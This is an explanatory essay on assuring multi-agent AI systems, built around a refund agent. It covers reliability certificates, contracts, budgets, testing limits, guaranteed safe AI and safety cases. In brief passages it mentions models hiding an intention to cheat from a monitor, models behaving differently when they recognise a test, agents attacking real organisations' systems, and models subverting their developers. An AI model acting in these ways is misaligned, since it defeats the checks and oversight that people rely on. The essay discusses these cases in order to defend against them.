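Measuring how often pairs of agents succeed together narrows the possible range of a chain's success rate. Suppose three agents each succeed on 90% of requests, and each pair succeeds together on 85%. The first agent succeeds while the second fails on 5% of requests, and succeeds while the third fails on 5%. All three therefore succeed on at least 90 − 5 − 5 = 80% of requests, and on at most 85%, because no pair does better. The pair measurements shrink the range from 70–90% to 80–85%, with no assumption about why the agents fail together.

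*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* turns this reasoning into a certificate. For three agents, there are eight possible patterns of success and failure. Software calculates the lowest chance that all the agents succeed under any set of probabilities for those patterns that fits the measured rates. Because these rates come from a limited number of tests, the calculation lets each one vary within a confidence interval. The resulting lower bound holds with 95% confidence if the test tasks are independent of each other and typical of the work.

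A test of this used four agents and 717 tasks. All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. The certified floor was 24.6% based on the results for single agents and pairs. Adding the results for groups of three raised it to 41.2%.

A shop that can run its whole chain on test requests should do that instead of relying on the certificate. A direct count of the same 717 results supports a floor of about 50%. The certificate is useful when the owner can test only parts of the chain together, perhaps because different companies run them. Its calculation doubles in size with each additional agent, so it suits four agents but not fifty.

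Another approach is to fit a standard statistical model of how failures overlap, but this can be worse than having no certificate. In one simulation, the fitted model matched the rates for each agent and each pair but was wrong about how often all three agents succeeded together. Its 95% floor should have been below the true reliability in at least 95% of trials, but it was below in only 36% of trials with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000. The floor did worse with more tasks because the extra data narrowed the model's estimate around the wrong value. The new certificate's floor held in every trial.

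The paper also offers a certificate for owners who keep checking the results and stop testing once the results look good. With ordinary statistics, this habit makes a false pass more likely. With the certificate, at most 4.7% of 8,000 simulated test runs of a system that just missed its target ended in a false pass, within the 5% allowed.

The researchers have withdrawn the patent claim on the first paper's formulas and published their code, so others can check the results. However, they measured only whether agents kept their contracts, so it is still unknown whether keeping them was worthwhile.

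### How one contract supports another

Rules that allow no failures need logic instead of statistics. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, explain how to combine two assume-guarantee contracts, in which a part owes its guarantee G only while its assumption A holds:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The sign ∩ means "and", ∪ means "or", and ¬ means "not". Before using the formula, engineers extend each guarantee to cover every history in which its own assumption fails. For the policy lookup and the refund agent, the contracts look like this:

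| | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Policy lookup | Head office enters every policy change on time | The lookup returns the policy in force |
| Refund agent | The policy it receives is in force, and payment records are at most 15 minutes old | The agent pays only what that policy allows |
| Both together | Head office enters every policy change on time, and payment records are at most 15 minutes old | The shop pays only what the policy in force allows |

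The last row omits the agent's assumption about the policy because the lookup's guarantee makes it true. Engineers say the guarantee *discharges* the assumption.

A day when head office is on time and the payment records are fresh shows how the formula produces the last row. If both parts keep their guarantees, the lookup returns the right policy, so both assumptions hold. If either part breaks its guarantee, the second half of the formula applies. The combined assumption holds in both cases, so any wrongful refund counts as a failure of the system, not of its surroundings.

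If head office is late, the lookup may return an old policy without breaking its contract, and the agent may then pay the wrong amount without breaking its own. The combined contract guarantees nothing in this case because neither half of the formula covers it.

*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) explains that engineers generally can't just delete the quantities that connect two parts, because those quantities constrain each other. If an engineer crossed out the agent's assumption about the policy and kept the rest, the contract would depend only on payment records and would fail whenever head office is late.

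The formula also exposes circular trust. Suppose the refund agent's contract assumes that a reviewer has checked the customer's claim, and the reviewer's contract assumes that the agent has. If neither checks, both still meet their contracts, and the shop may pay a fraudster. The combined assumption excludes this case, which shows the engineers that someone has to check the claim.

Checking one system's assumptions against another's guarantees can't detect when their contracts use the same words differently. A policy lookup might return the policy in force today, while the agent needs the one from the day of purchase. Both contracts use the phrase "in force", so the agent's assumption appears to be met. A test with a lamp bought just before a policy change would reveal the mistake.

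### Replacing one part

A new contract *refines* an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. In symbols, (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G. Meyer's rule for subcontractors is the same idea. For example, a new lookup that also tolerates late policy changes refines the old contract, but one that requires a product code in the request does not, because the old lookup didn't need a code.

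Refinement lets different suppliers work separately. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) shows that engineers can refine two compatible contracts independently and the results will still fit together. The shop could therefore replace the lookup without changing the refund agent's contract. This works if the new lookup always meets its own contract, which software can ensure when the lookup is a database query. If a language model interprets the policy, the shop has to go back to failure rates and budgets.

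### Budgets for tokens, time and money

Agents that delegate work can also run up costs, as in the case of the two agents whose requests for clarification cost $47,000. Ye and Tan designed their contracts in January 2026 to prevent this. They write a contract as C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). Suppose the refund agent hires another agent to investigate disputed claims:

| Part | For the investigating agent |
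|---|---|
| I, inputs | One claim, with its order number |
| O, outputs | A recommendation in a set format |
| S, skills | Read orders and photographs, but make no payments |
| R, resources | 50,000 tokens, 10 database searches and 50 cents |
| T, time | Five minutes from the start |
| Φ, success criteria | The recommendation cites the order and the policy |
| Ψ, termination conditions | A budget or the time runs out, somebody cancels, or an error makes it impossible to continue |

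Each success criterion has a weight, and the agent fulfils the contract when the total weight of the criteria it meets reaches a threshold. This sum should exclude prohibited actions, just as test averages do.

The contract begins as *drafted* and becomes *active* once the system has reserved the resources. It ends as *fulfilled*, *violated* if the system exhausts a budget, *expired* if time runs out, or *terminated* if somebody cancels it. The refund agent needs an instruction for each ending. If an investigation expires, for instance, the claim should go to staff because the customer is still waiting.

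When an agent delegates, the budgets it gives out must not total more than its own. If the refund agent has 100,000 tokens and keeps 10% in reserve, it can give three helpers 30,000 each. If one helper finishes after using 5,000, the remaining 25,000 return to a shared pool. The same rule should apply to refunds. If the shop gives two agents the full $60,000 daily cap each instead of dividing it between them, they can pay out $120,000 a day.

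Token limits are less exact than payment limits. The amount of a refund is set before the payment system releases the money, but the number of tokens a model call uses is final only when the call ends, so one long call can exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 50,000 tokens and a call can use at most 8,000, including its input. The software then has to refuse new calls once the agent has used more than 42,000. If three agents share the limit and work at the same time, their calls could use 24,000 tokens together, so the software has to refuse new calls once the agents have used more than 26,000.

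### What budgets achieved in four experiments

Ye and Tan tested their contracts with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, which are old models by now:

| Task | Main result |
|---|---|
| Two agents write and review code for 70 problems | 90% fewer tokens with a contract |
| Three agents research 50 topics | Delegated budgets never added up to more than the total |
| One agent solves 50 logic puzzles under three contracts | 70% correct under the tightest contract, 86% under the loosest |
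| One agent writes messages for 24 crises | 23% fewer tokens with a contract, and no significant difference in quality |

The 90% reduction is from 34,606 tokens per problem to 3,461. The agents without a contract had no token limit, were allowed six rounds of revision instead of three, and were told nothing about a budget. Their average was below the contract's limit of 50,000 tokens, so that limit alone can't explain most of the saving. Their token use also varied enormously, which suggests that a few runaway attempts raised the average. A comparison with a simple limit of three rounds would show how much the rest of the contract adds.

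The agents also solved fewer of the 70 problems with a contract, 37 instead of 42. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss. At a refund desk, a loss of that size would send about 14,000 more requests a year to staff, which would take them nearly 1,200 hours at five minutes each. If a million tokens cost a dollar, the shop would save about $6,200 on tokens, or roughly $5 for each extra hour of staff time.

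In the research experiment, one agent used 56,000 tokens from a budget of 40,000 before the software stopped it. Ye and Tan still report zero violations because their rule concerns how the parent agent divides the budget, so this result does not mean that every agent stayed within its budget.

On the puzzles, 26% of attempts ran out of time under the tightest contract, which allowed 30 seconds and no extended reasoning. In the crisis experiment, however, limits helped an agent finish one task. Without a contract, an agent kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it.

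### Passing on authority and claims

A budget limits what a helper can spend but not whom it can persuade. Suppose the agent that writes to customers has no authority to pay, but asks the refund agent to send someone $150. If the refund agent obeys, the first agent has in effect gained the power to make payments. The shop needs some rules for authority:

- An agent may pass on only authority that it has, and only as much as the task needs.
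- Several helpers share one limit, and each of them counts towards it.
- Before a payment, software checks the authority of whoever made the request as well as that of the agent carrying it out.
- No agent may approve its own request by sending it through another agent.

Xiao and colleagues include a test for whether a caller has a given permission, so software could enforce the third rule. They call their system only a first step towards combining agents' contracts.

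Rules can also conflict across agents. Among its conditions for combining agents, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* requires that no agent's contract allow what the next one's prohibits. For example, the refund agent must never give a customer more than the price paid, but the agent that writes to customers might be allowed to offer vouchers. A customer could then receive both a full refund and a voucher, even though neither agent broke its own rules.

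A claim can seem more certain each time an agent repeats it. For example, a customer writes that her lamp arrived broken. The first agent summarises this as "lamp arrived broken", the second records "item faulty", and the third pays her based on that record, although nobody has looked at the lamp. To prevent this, each agent should pass on who made the claim, when, and which record supports it. A claim without a supporting record should stay labelled as unverified, however many agents repeat it. If a search failed, every later agent has to receive "unknown", not "none".

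Software can enforce part of this. Xiao and colleagues' system can detect when one agent reads data that another wrote. The shop could require the order to be checked again after each such handover and before any payment. These checks would catch an invented purchase, but not a false claim about the lamp.

### When a supplier changes the model

Suppose the policy lookup uses a rented model, and the supplier replaces it without telling the shop. The contract still guarantees that the lookup returns the policy in force, but the shop's evidence for this came from the old model. A certificate from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* covers only the models, tasks and arrangement of agents in the test, so replacing the model invalidates it.

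Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), proposes attaching each piece of safety evidence to a hash of the model it describes, along with the test conditions. If the model changes, so does the hash, and software can block the release until somebody repeats the tests. Computing the hash requires the model's files, which a company that rents a model doesn't have. The supplier may also change the model without changing its version name.

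Zhao also suggests rules for combining evidence. In one example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 work together, and a "conservative" rule gives the pair the lower score. But if the scores are success rates and both models have to be right, the pair's success rate could be as low as 0.4, by the same arithmetic that gave 70% for three agents at 90%.

Changing one agent can also affect another that stays the same. In the experiments on shared failures, Mistral Small as the second agent failed 37% of tasks when it received work from a model of about the same ability, and 6% when the work came from Grok 4.5. A worse first agent could raise the second agent's failure rate. The refund agent's error rate therefore depends partly on the lookup, so the shop has to test them together after changing either one.

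A reviewer can also come to share the weaknesses of the system it checks. Suppose the refund agent and its reviewer run on different models, and the reviewer's supplier switches to the one behind the refund agent. The reviewer might score at least as well as before on its own tests while making more of the same mistakes as the refund agent. If each misjudges 1 request in 100 and their failures overlap by 90%, about 1,900 wrongful refunds a year would get past both, compared with 20 if their failures were independent.

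The shop can run a fixed set of requests through the whole chain every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. If the answers change unexpectedly, the shop should treat the lookup's guarantee as unproven. The refund agent's assumption about the policy is then unsupported, so payments should wait for staff until the chain passes its tests again. Under the standard agreements, the supplier would probably owe the shop nothing for the delay.

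## Verifying that the specification is kept

The shop's fixed set of daily requests can reveal changes in the chain's answers, but a few hundred requests are far too few to show that wrongful refunds stay below 1 in 10,000. Besides testing, engineers can check a specification by proving that a program obeys a rule or by monitoring the program while it runs.

| Method | What engineers examine | What they can conclude | What they have to assume |
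|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every behaviour of a mathematical model of the system | The model never breaks the rule | The real system behaves like the model |
| Testing | A sample of runs | The failure rate is probably below a certain figure | Future requests resemble the sample, and graders notice failures |
| Monitoring | The run in progress | The system has not broken the rule so far | The monitor receives every action and can recognise a violation |

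A monitor that reads the agent's trace can block a forbidden payment, but it can't predict how the agent will treat the next customer. It also works better with some models than others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to catch than one that leaves that intention out of its reasoning.

### Proving a spending limit

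The refund agent's hourly limit is simple enough to prove by hand. Let T be the total paid in the last hour. The payment system releases a refund of x dollars only if T + x is at most 5,000.

T starts at zero. Suppose T is at most 5,000 when a request arrives. If the system rejects the refund, T doesn't change. If it pays the refund, the check ensures that the new total is also at most 5,000. Older refunds drop out of the total as time passes, which only lowers it. So T never exceeds 5,000, however many requests arrive and whatever the language model outputs.

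This proof treats requests as arriving one at a time. Suppose T is 4,800 and two $200 refunds arrive together. If the software reads the total for both refunds before updating it, it will approve both, and T will reach 5,200. The proof is correct for its model, but the real program differs from that model. Engineers can make the second request wait for the first, then prove the rule again for a model that includes simultaneous requests. They still have to assume that the database and the hardware work as described, and that the agent can't reach the money another way.

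The shop needs tests to check whether the agent judges scratched lamps correctly. Nobody can write a similar proof for those decisions, because nobody has a formula for "faulty".

### Why the refund agent needs 29,956 clean tests

If the agent fails each test with probability p, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The shop wants this chance to be at most 5% for an agent that only just misses the limit:

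(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 in 10,000, n is 29,956. When p is small, n is close to 3/p, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Passing gives the shop 95% confidence in the sense that an agent at or above the limit would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time.

Many good agents would fail this test too. An agent that makes 1 wrongful refund in 20,000 requests, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 tests without one. The shop can allow one failure if it runs about 47,400 tests, or two if it runs about 63,000.

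If staff take five minutes to establish the right decision for each request, 29,956 tests take them about 2,500 hours. They can save most of this time by testing only requests that don't justify a refund, because the payment system can prevent overpayments by itself. In the earlier example, 10,000 of the 200,000 requests are of this kind, and the agent is allowed to wrongly pay 1 in 500 of them. Showing that it stays within this limit takes 1,497 clean tests, or about 125 hours. But the saving depends on the mix of requests. If the number of unjustified requests doubles, the permitted rate falls to 1 in 1,000 and the shop needs 2,995 tests.

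The tests also have to be independent. Engineers who run 200 cases five times each can't put 1,000 into the formula, because they have tested only 200 situations. If the graders notice only half of all wrongful refunds, 29,956 apparently clean tests support a limit of 1 in 5,000. The evidence is weaker still if the model can recognise a test, because it may behave differently with real customers.

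### What carries over to a new model

The count of checked requests starts again with each new model. The shop receives 29,956 requests in about 55 days, but if staff check only a tenth of them, checking 29,956 takes about 18 months. The supplier may well replace the model before then.

Some evidence survives the change. The proof about the hourly limit doesn't involve the model at all, so it holds for the next one too. The shop can also reuse evidence about the old model's judgement by comparing the two models' decisions. Any wrongful refund by the new model falls on a request that the old model also wrongly paid, or on one that the old model didn't pay. Therefore:

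new model's error rate ≤ old model's error rate + rate of newly introduced errors

Suppose the shop's records put the old model's rate at no more than 1 in 20,000. The new model may then add at most another 1 in 20,000. To show that it stays within this limit, the shop has to run 59,914 past requests through the new model without finding a new error. Staff only have to examine the requests that the new model pays and the old model didn't. If that happens once in 200 requests, they examine about 300, which takes 25 hours.

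This saving lowers the shop's confidence in the limit from 95% to 90%, because each of the two estimates has up to a 5% chance of being misleading. Old conversations are also an imperfect test, because the new model may ask a question that the customer never had a chance to answer.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some reliability requirements are too strict to verify by sampling, however clever the method. In "The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software" (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software that is allowed to fail catastrophically only about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test of that requirement would have to last 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 34 years, and the test would have to restart after any repair.

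Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular workaround of running several separately written programs and letting them vote. The calculated reliability depends on the programs failing independently, and nobody could test that assumption to the required precision either. In the experiments with pairs of language models, both models often failed on the same tasks, which suggests that the problem is at least as bad for AI.

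Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for automated cars in "Driving to Safety" (2016). About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

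It is easy to claim too much from a clean record. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a million miles without a safety driver's intervention suggests a failure rate that is probably below one in a million miles. The evidence for that limit is weak, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of such a record. At 95% confidence, the record shows only that the rate is below about three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that even their inference could stop holding if other drivers get used to automated cars and drive more aggressively around them.

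One reply to these calculations is that engineers rarely start from complete ignorance. Suppose the shop has good reason to think that a new model has a 90% chance of meeting its limit of 1 in 10,000, and that a faulty model would fail at a rate of at least 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the model is faulty falls from 10% to about 4%, so the shop would reach its 95% with a thirtieth of the tests.

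The result depends mostly on the second assumption. If a faulty model might fail only once in 5,000 requests, the same 1,000 tests lower the chance of a fault from 10% to just 9%. Prior evidence therefore helps most when a faulty model would probably fail often, and the shop has to explain why it expects that.

The other reply is to simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur, since most miles are uneventful, and then correct for how rare they are. Feng and colleagues (2023) reported in "Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles" that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Testing the refund agent only on unjustified requests is a mild version of the same method. But the simulation contains only the dangers that somebody thought to include, and the correction needs a good estimate of how often each one occurs.

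### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can never justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade, which they credit to a deeper theory of engineering.

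*Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of methods that attach a quantitative guarantee to a system. Each method has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

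The world model lets engineers check outcomes as well as outputs. Without one, they can prove that an infusion pump never exceeds a set dose, but not that the dose won't harm the patient, because that depends on the patient's body.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5, and specifications from 0 to 7, by how much safety each approach would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | A specification for the refund desk |
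|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | People judge the results | Staff review refunds |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | The returns policy in a prompt |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties | Limits on amounts and accounts |
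| 4 | Models that engineers have verified against the laws of physics | Formal logic in which neural networks recognise some concepts | "Pay only for faulty items", with a network that recognises faults |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that an AI assembled from parts people audited | The whole policy, drafted by an AI and checked piece by piece |
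| 6 | | Comprehensive formal rules written by hand | The whole policy, written by engineers |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every situation | Nobody knows how to write this |

The proof of the hourly limit makes no assumption about customers, so it combines a level 3 specification with something close to a level 5 world model. A system can also mix levels. For example, engineers might model a payment database very precisely and people's behaviour loosely.

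Guarantees vary in strength too. The strongest is a proof that the system always meets the specification, according to the world model. A weaker one puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The weakest is an estimate of that limit that approaches the true value as the verifier does more computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1 in 10,000, this bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps but practically zero over the shop's 200,000 requests a year. A proof about a long period therefore needs an extremely accurate world model. Supporters suggest verifying a system for a short period at a time and moving it to a safe state if nobody can renew the guarantee.

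### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple started at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It has £59 million in funding and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that the most capable AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

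The plan has since changed substantially. ARIA (2025) reported that it had decided not to select a team for the machine-learning work shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple had come to expect ordinary progress in AI to soon provide many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that £18 million moved from that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he has become an adviser.

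Many of the tools work because a proof can be hard to find but easy to check. For example, engineers can show that a controller always returns a power grid to its normal state by finding a quantity that falls at every step until the grid is back to normal. An AI can search for this quantity, and nobody has to trust the AI because a small, well-tested program checks the result. Ammann notes that people then have to audit the specification and its assumptions with special care, since everything else depends on them.

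ARIA also cancelled its planned second round of applications in physical industries and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects that share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. One earlier project's team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The team is still working with companies to turn the models into products.

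ARIA describes its main demonstrations as future work, so the programme has yet to show that its tools can make a capable AI safe in a real industry. The best evidence for the approach comes from older work on conventional software. In the 2010s, DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a programme called HACMS that built formally verified software for drones and other vehicles. This took a great deal of expert labour, and ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of it.

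### Dickson's objections and the replies

In "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs can't give strong guarantees about the physical world. One of his examples is a guarantee that a DNA synthesis machine will never make a dangerous virus. He argued that to know how dangerous a new virus is, scientists would have to simulate a whole human body at the molecular level, which is far beyond them. They would also need impossibly precise measurements of the body's initial state.

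Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model doesn't need to be exact if it errs on the safe side. The machine could check whether any of a virus's proteins might let it enter a human cell, and refuse to make the virus if so, without having to predict how ill it would make someone. Supporters admit that this would also block some useful gene therapies. The same approach works for people's behaviour. A proof about the payment system can cover anything a customer might type, so nobody has to predict the input.

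This reply is convincing when the harm has to pass through a narrow point that software can check, such as a payment, but less so for DNA. A rule about viruses entering cells does not cover a toxin that does its damage outside cells, and nobody has yet built the proposed check.

Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure of harm would be subject to Goodhart's law. Supporters concede that the method suits chatbots poorly because ordinary language is too open, and they recommend it for electricity grids, supply chains and software.

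Some critics are frustrated that advocates cite closed, well-understood tasks when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but general AI when arguing that they are urgent. The complaint is fair, because a guarantee for an electricity grid would be valuable but wouldn't make a general office agent safe.

The most basic objection is that a proof covers only the model, not the world. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, an accurate enough world model must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because an AI might predict the world well with a model that no person can inspect, and they accept that accuracy and clarity may conflict.

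Supporters would also compare the world model with incoming data while the system runs, and switch to a backup if the two don't match. The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring checks this, so it complements the guarantee, contrary to one critic's reply that a real guarantee would make monitoring unnecessary.

Dickson also doubted that AI would help with this work before it was too late. That doubt seems less justified in 2026, now that AI agents write software faster than people can check it.

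For a narrow, digital task like paying refunds, the other objections lose much of their force in one part of the work and none in the other:

| Objection | Limits on payments | Deciding whether a lamp is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| The world resists exact modelling | Minor, because amounts and account numbers are exact | Serious, because the agent has only the customer's description |
| Specifications are hard to write | Minor, because each rule takes a line or two | Serious, because "faulty" has no formula |
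| The proof covers only the model | Real, but engineers can look for differences, such as two requests at once | Serious, because any proof would depend on an unproven idea of "faulty" |

The shop should therefore ask for proofs about the payment system and settle for tests and samples of the agent's judgement.

### Assuring the whole system

This division of labour is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for AI in general. They distinguish "safe AI", which means making the model itself trustworthy, from the safe use of AI, which means building a system that stays safe when the model is wrong. As AI takes over more of a system, developers tend to rely on "safe AI", which Bloomfield and Rushby think provides little credible assurance.

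One argument is that a language model has a huge number of defects, each rare. Further training removes some, and a better prompt may prevent others, but nobody can find them all. Engineers can trust conventional software because they know exactly how it works. They don't know this about a language model, so they should treat it as an untrusted component and surround it with enough layers of checks that no single failure causes an accident.

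Engineers also need to know a system's purpose to determine how dependable it must be. The same model could issue refunds, where a mistake costs up to $200, or control an infusion pump, where a mistake could kill someone. A general trustworthiness score for the model doesn't help the owner of either system much. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want regulation to target the deployed system and its use.

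Many developers already add *guardrails*, filters that block dangerous requests or answers. A guardrail is outside the model, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, but it is often a language model too. Its record on known attacks is then only more test evidence, and attackers will look for requests it misses. Like any AI reviewer, it may also make the same mistakes as the model it protects.

The incidents of 2026 partly support Bloomfield and Rushby. Agents reached real organisations' systems through gaps in the surrounding software, and better containment would have stopped them. But the choice of model also mattered, since Mythos 5 began the attack far more often than other models when Anthropic replayed the incident. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it couldn't rely on isolated environments alone. It now uses several layers of protection, depending more on containment during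 training and more on the model's own behaviour once the model has wider access.

Checks outside the model can provide most of the assurance that the refund agent keeps to its specification. A general office agent has no single payment system to guard, so its owner has more reason to care which model it uses.

### Safety cases

An owner who combines proofs, tests and drills needs a way to show that together they are enough. Makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems write a *safety case*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the refund agent, the context is sales on the shop's own site, up to $200 each, and the argument could rest on four claims:

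| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay a stranger's account | A proof of the payment rule, and an attempt to break it with the agent's credentials | Any change to the payment software |
| The agent makes at most 20 wrongful refunds a year | Clean tests, and staff checks of paid requests | A new model, or a different mix of requests |
| A sudden fault costs at most $5,000 before a manager restarts payments | The proof of the hourly limit, and a drill | A higher limit |
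| Staff can take over | Timed practice sessions | Trained staff leaving |

Setting out the argument this way exposes gaps. For example, none of the four claims covers customers the agent wrongly refuses, so a critic could fairly object that the agent is safe only for the shop.

A safety case can also end up only confirming what its writers already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

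*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to companies that develop the most advanced models, with the expectation that they can explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It does not cover companies that build products on those models, so a shop that did so would have to write its own safety case. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York see significant limitations in the versions of safety cases that AI alignment researchers have produced so far.

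On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that it can't yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new complexity.

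The documents would cover how training discourages misbehaviour and how the developer contains the model and monitors the run. The guidelines don't cover using a model inside the company or releasing it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They include keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trust them after an incident.

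卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would review a safety case:

1. A colleague outside the case's authorship writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
2. The training team responds to the report.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
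5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company follows a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent report addresses the Nimrod problem directly, because it gives someone the job of doubting the argument. The single veto also makes it easier to stop a run than to start one. But everyone in this process works for the company, which could lose its lead over competitors during a long pause. OpenAI would let internal oversight bodies and auditors examine the documents, which helps only if they are willing to contradict its leaders.

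By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It also signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its models and safeguards. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers.

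Apollo plans to publish its conclusions along with the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors. But he points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outsiders the same access as employees, and that these agreements fall short of that.
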